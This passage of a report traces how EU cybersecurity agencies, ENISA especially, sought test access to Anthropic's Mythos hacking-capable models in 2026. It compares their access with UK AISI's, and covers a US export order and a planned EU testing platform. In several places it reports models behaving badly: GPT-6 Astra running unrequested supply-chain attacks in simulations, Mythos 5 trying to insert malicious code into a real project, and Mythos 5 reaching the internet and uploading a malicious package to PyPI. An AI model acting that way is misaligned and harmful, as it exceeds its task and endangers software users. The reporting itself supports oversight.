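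| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed, as the second model to do so | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Shah (2026) reports the figures for the newer version in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to prove that its success rate on the first range had doubled. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. The result on the second range makes real progress more likely, because no model had completed that range before.

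In April the model had failed on Cooling Tower, but according to AISI it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the test showed little about how it would handle the industrial control equipment. An agency that read only "failed the industrial test" could have wrongly reassured power companies for a month. The model's performance was also still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might have got further.

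UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, which supports Strubel's other point, that similar models would soon follow Mythos. According to The Decoder, the institute thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. If so, a developer that restricts one model cannot keep the ability itself out of circulation for long.

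UK AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The earlier rate means almost threefold growth in a year, and the later one almost sixfold. At the faster rate, an agency that waits five months for access tests a model that is about one doubling behind the trend.

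The continental agencies therefore knew how well Mythos did in a test run by another organisation, but not which flaws it had found in the software their countries use, and they couldn't choose the targets. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government had already acted on the institute's findings, but did not say how.

### May: pressure on Anthropic and an offer from OpenAI

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to request access to Claude Mythos for ENISA. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new generation of hacking tools. The parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice.

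Officials at the hearing expressed less alarm than the letter did. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already successfully using weaker models to repair their own flaws. He expected a few painful years but thought AI would help defenders in the end. Despina Spanou, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, argued that the discussion was about all models of this kind and that Europe should not neglect basic protection, such as putting existing cybersecurity rules into national law.

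This was sensible advice for a hospital on what to do next. AISI gave much the same advice after its own tests, recommending regular updates, strict access controls and good logging. But to learn how much time its hospitals have, a government needs tests of the newest models.

George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. Politico reported the offer on 11 May. Osborne said that OpenAI had also begun to contact member states, so the BSI and ANSSI may have received offers too, though neither has said so publicly. LaCasse describes the offer as part of an effort by Anthropic's competitors to position themselves as alternatives. OpenAI seems to have wanted to gain goodwill by offering access while Anthropic was refusing it.

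Anthropic sent a representative to a later hearing, though not the head of public policy the committee had asked for. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak still said afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe", according to IAPP.

### June: a promise and an export order

In late May, Commission representatives travelled to San Francisco to negotiate ENISA's entry into Project Glasswing, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision on 1 June, citing people familiar with the matter. ENISA would be the first EU body with access to Claude Mythos.

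Besides the parliament, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had pressed for access, according to The Next Web. They had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including NATO, bringing the total to about 200, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026).

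ENISA was an understandable choice as the first EU member. It has existed since 2004 and can pass a warning to 27 countries at once. ENISA (2026) describes its tasks as contributing to cyber policy, running certification schemes, cooperating with member states and helping Europe prepare for future threats. But none of these tasks resembles UK AISI's work, and ENISA had no public record of testing frontier models.

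The promise did not immediately lead to tests. In mid-June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, stol.it reports. Even the company's staff outside the United States could not use them.

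Anthropic said the government gave no detailed reasons. The company suspected that the government feared hackers could bypass Fable's safeguards and gain access to the full abilities of Mythos. IAPP notes that the cause remains disputed.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview version. ENISA probably lost, at least for a time, access that it had been promised but did not yet have. Anthropic and the EU were still negotiating the nature and scope of that access, and no report describes ENISA using the model before September.

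Strubel had warned the French inquiry about this danger six weeks before the order. He said that a foreign government could use export controls as a "kill switch" to cut off digital services, and that such risks were not theoretical. The June order was a mild case, since it affected two models while Anthropic's others kept running, and IAPP rejects the comparison with a kill switch. But the other models are a poor substitute for an agency that wants to test the most capable model available.

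In Germany, the order caused a debate about dependence. Ralf Wintergerst, the president of Bitkom, said that access to the strongest models depended on the goodwill of the US government. Anselm Küsters of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a think tank in Freiburg, doubted the official reasoning because hackers can try to bypass any model's safeguards. He called the order a political instrument.

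The United States eased its restrictions in stages. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first step on 27 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

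An interruption like this especially harms defenders who rely on the tool. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the average time needed to repair flaws fell by roughly 47% in 2025, as AI-assisted scanning spread, and argues that the gain depends on reliable access.

### September: ENISA begins to test

On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The confirmation came 156 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 101 days after the first report of the promised access. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

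The table compares ENISA's access with that of the British institute.

| Model | Announced or released | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Results published on 13 April | Promised a place in Glasswing by 1 June; no known use |
| Mythos 5 | By mid-June | Testing by July | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
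| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release | Testing by 10 September |

ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one week, compared with several months for Mythos 5, but Astra was already on general release and Europeans could buy it. Lending Mythos 5 to a foreign agency was a bigger step for its developer because the model was restricted. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI switched off Astra's safeguards for ENISA.

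It is also unclear what ENISA is doing with Mythos 5. Anthropic limits the agency to defensive use. That covers searching European software for flaws but may not cover a test in which the model attacks a simulated power company, even though such a test is also defensive in purpose. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of the model ENISA has.

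ENISA negotiated access to the model rather than getting it through a formal evaluation under the AI Act, so The Next Web's description of the tests as one of the first examples of the Act at work is doubtful.

ENISA does not appear to have published any results by early December, almost three months after the tests became public. It may have reported confidentially to the Commission or to national agencies. Results about unpatched flaws should stay secret for a while, but success rates on a cyber range are less sensitive. UK AISI published its first figures for Mythos Preview within a week, and on 28 September it published a study of GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unrequested attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Until ENISA publishes something comparable, outsiders can't judge whether it is evaluating these models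 or mainly using them.

Even less is publicly known about the national agencies. There appears to be no public report of the BSI testing Mythos. The September statements named only ENISA, so it is unclear whether ANSSI, INESIA or the new German institute has since used the model. Anthropic has not named every member of Glasswing, so one of these bodies could have joined without an announcement. Germany also signed a joint statement with Britain on 30 June about understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. This may also help the BSI learn what British testers found, as long as the testers' agreements with developers allow them to share it.

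Plattner had become more critical by October. She called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient and predicted "unruhige Zeiten" (turbulent times), according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

### Britain goes without Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, the same month that ENISA gained access, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time that Anthropic left the institute out of testing before a release.

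Anthropic has not explained the decision. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. Publicly, a government spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* includes several very different reactions to the episode from outside observers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "just the start" and thought Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regretted the loss for safety because he considers the British institute more capable overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and copyright,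 concluded that an institute dependent on voluntary participation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

One withheld model is not enough to show a trend, particularly when OpenAI did the opposite in the same week. But it weakens the assumption, common in the German debate, that a government will get access to the models if it builds a good enough institute.

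### Why it took five months

American policy, which Europeans blamed in June, explains only part of the delay. For about two and a half weeks Anthropic could not lawfully have given Mythos 5 to ENISA, and the restriction to approved American organisations probably caused further delay over the summer. But there was no such order in April and May, and the policy did not keep every foreign tester away. Anthropic says that UK AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and AISI (2026) identifies Mythos 5 as the model that tried to insert malicious code into a real project during the institute's tests in July. Either the institute had permission that ENISA lacked, or it had begun those tests before the order.

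The Commission itself encouraged the view that a lack of legal powers explained the lack of access. In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if it needed it, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Laura Caroli, a researcher who had helped draft the AI Act, thought Anthropic could sideline the EU because it had not released Mythos on the European market. The legal position was less clear because, according to The Decoder, the EU's guidelines also count a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service offered in the EU or affects people's rights there.

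The Commission's powers may have helped to finish the negotiation, but there is no sign that they started it. Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and OpenAI made its own in May. Britain, which had no such powers, got the preview in April. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect, and Anthropic may well have preferred a voluntary arrangement to a formal demand, but the agency still received Mythos 5 rather than the newer 5.1.

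The Decoder mainly blames Europe's lack of a technical counterpart to UK AISI. By April the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their launch. A developer could expect useful results from it, but could not be sure of getting them from an untested agency. This explanation fits the events of April well, as well as the BSI's experience, since Anthropic was willing to talk to German specialists but did not let them run anything.

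In September, ENISA got access to Mythos 5, though it had not reached the UK AISI's technical level over the summer, and the UK AISI itself did not get Mythos 5.1. Something other than technical quality must have decided both cases.

Anthropic's own choice seems to explain more than the other three factors. The company decided who joined Glasswing and in what order, and said it kept the group small because of the danger of misuse. That concern was reasonable for a model that finds flaws in every major browser, and a larger group does make theft more likely. But it is a weaker reason for leaving out the BSI, which protects state secrets, while admitting 40 unnamed organisations. The other factors also influenced Anthropic's choices. A good evaluator was more attractive to it, the US government could overrule it, and European pressure made refusal harder. The Commission has not said whether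 that pressure made the difference.

If this is right, better laboratories in Bonn or Paris would improve the agencies' chances of access but not guarantee it. The easiest improvement would be to have an agreement ready before the next model appears. Anthropic and the EU reportedly spent much of the summer on the terms of access, and most of those terms hardly depend on the model, including permitted uses, security and the handling of newly found flaws.

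### The blueprint and the testing platform

The Commission and ENISA are preparing a European blueprint for "structured access" to advanced AI models, meaning agreed rules on who may use a restricted model and under what conditions. The plan includes a secure testing platform, which the Commission is developing with its research service, the Joint Research Centre. According to Techzine, it should be ready by the end of 2026.

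The case for a secure platform became much stronger during the year. On 9 September, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library used by programmers worldwide. An agency that tests such a model on an ordinary network could cause the kind of attack it is supposed to prevent. Few national agencies have needed an environment that can contain a skilled attacker, and building one for all of them to share would be cheaper than building 27.

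Developers would probably also find one shared European platform with known security easier to accept than separate requests from Berlin, Paris and The Hague.

It is not yet clear whether national agencies such as the BSI and ANSSI will be able to run their own tests on the platform. If only ENISA and the Commission can use it, the national agencies will still depend on what others choose to tell them. If they can bring their own simulated networks, the BSI could test a model against simulated control systems of German factories, and ANSSI could use a copy of a French hospital's network. They might hesitate if the AI Office can see the results, because a simulation of a power station's network that is accurate enough to be useful would also show outsiders where the real network is weak.

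The blueprint will also need deadlines. Techzine reports that ENISA stresses speed because the most advanced models keep improving. ENISA received Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already nine days old. A useful rule would fix the number of days between a developer's first release to outside partners and the start of European tests. It would also cover new versions automatically, so that the agencies need not renegotiate each time. A voluntary blueprint could not force a developer to accept such a rule, and no European rule can override an American export order. For those cases the agencies will need tests they can run on models with public weights, which are only a few months behind closed models in hacking.
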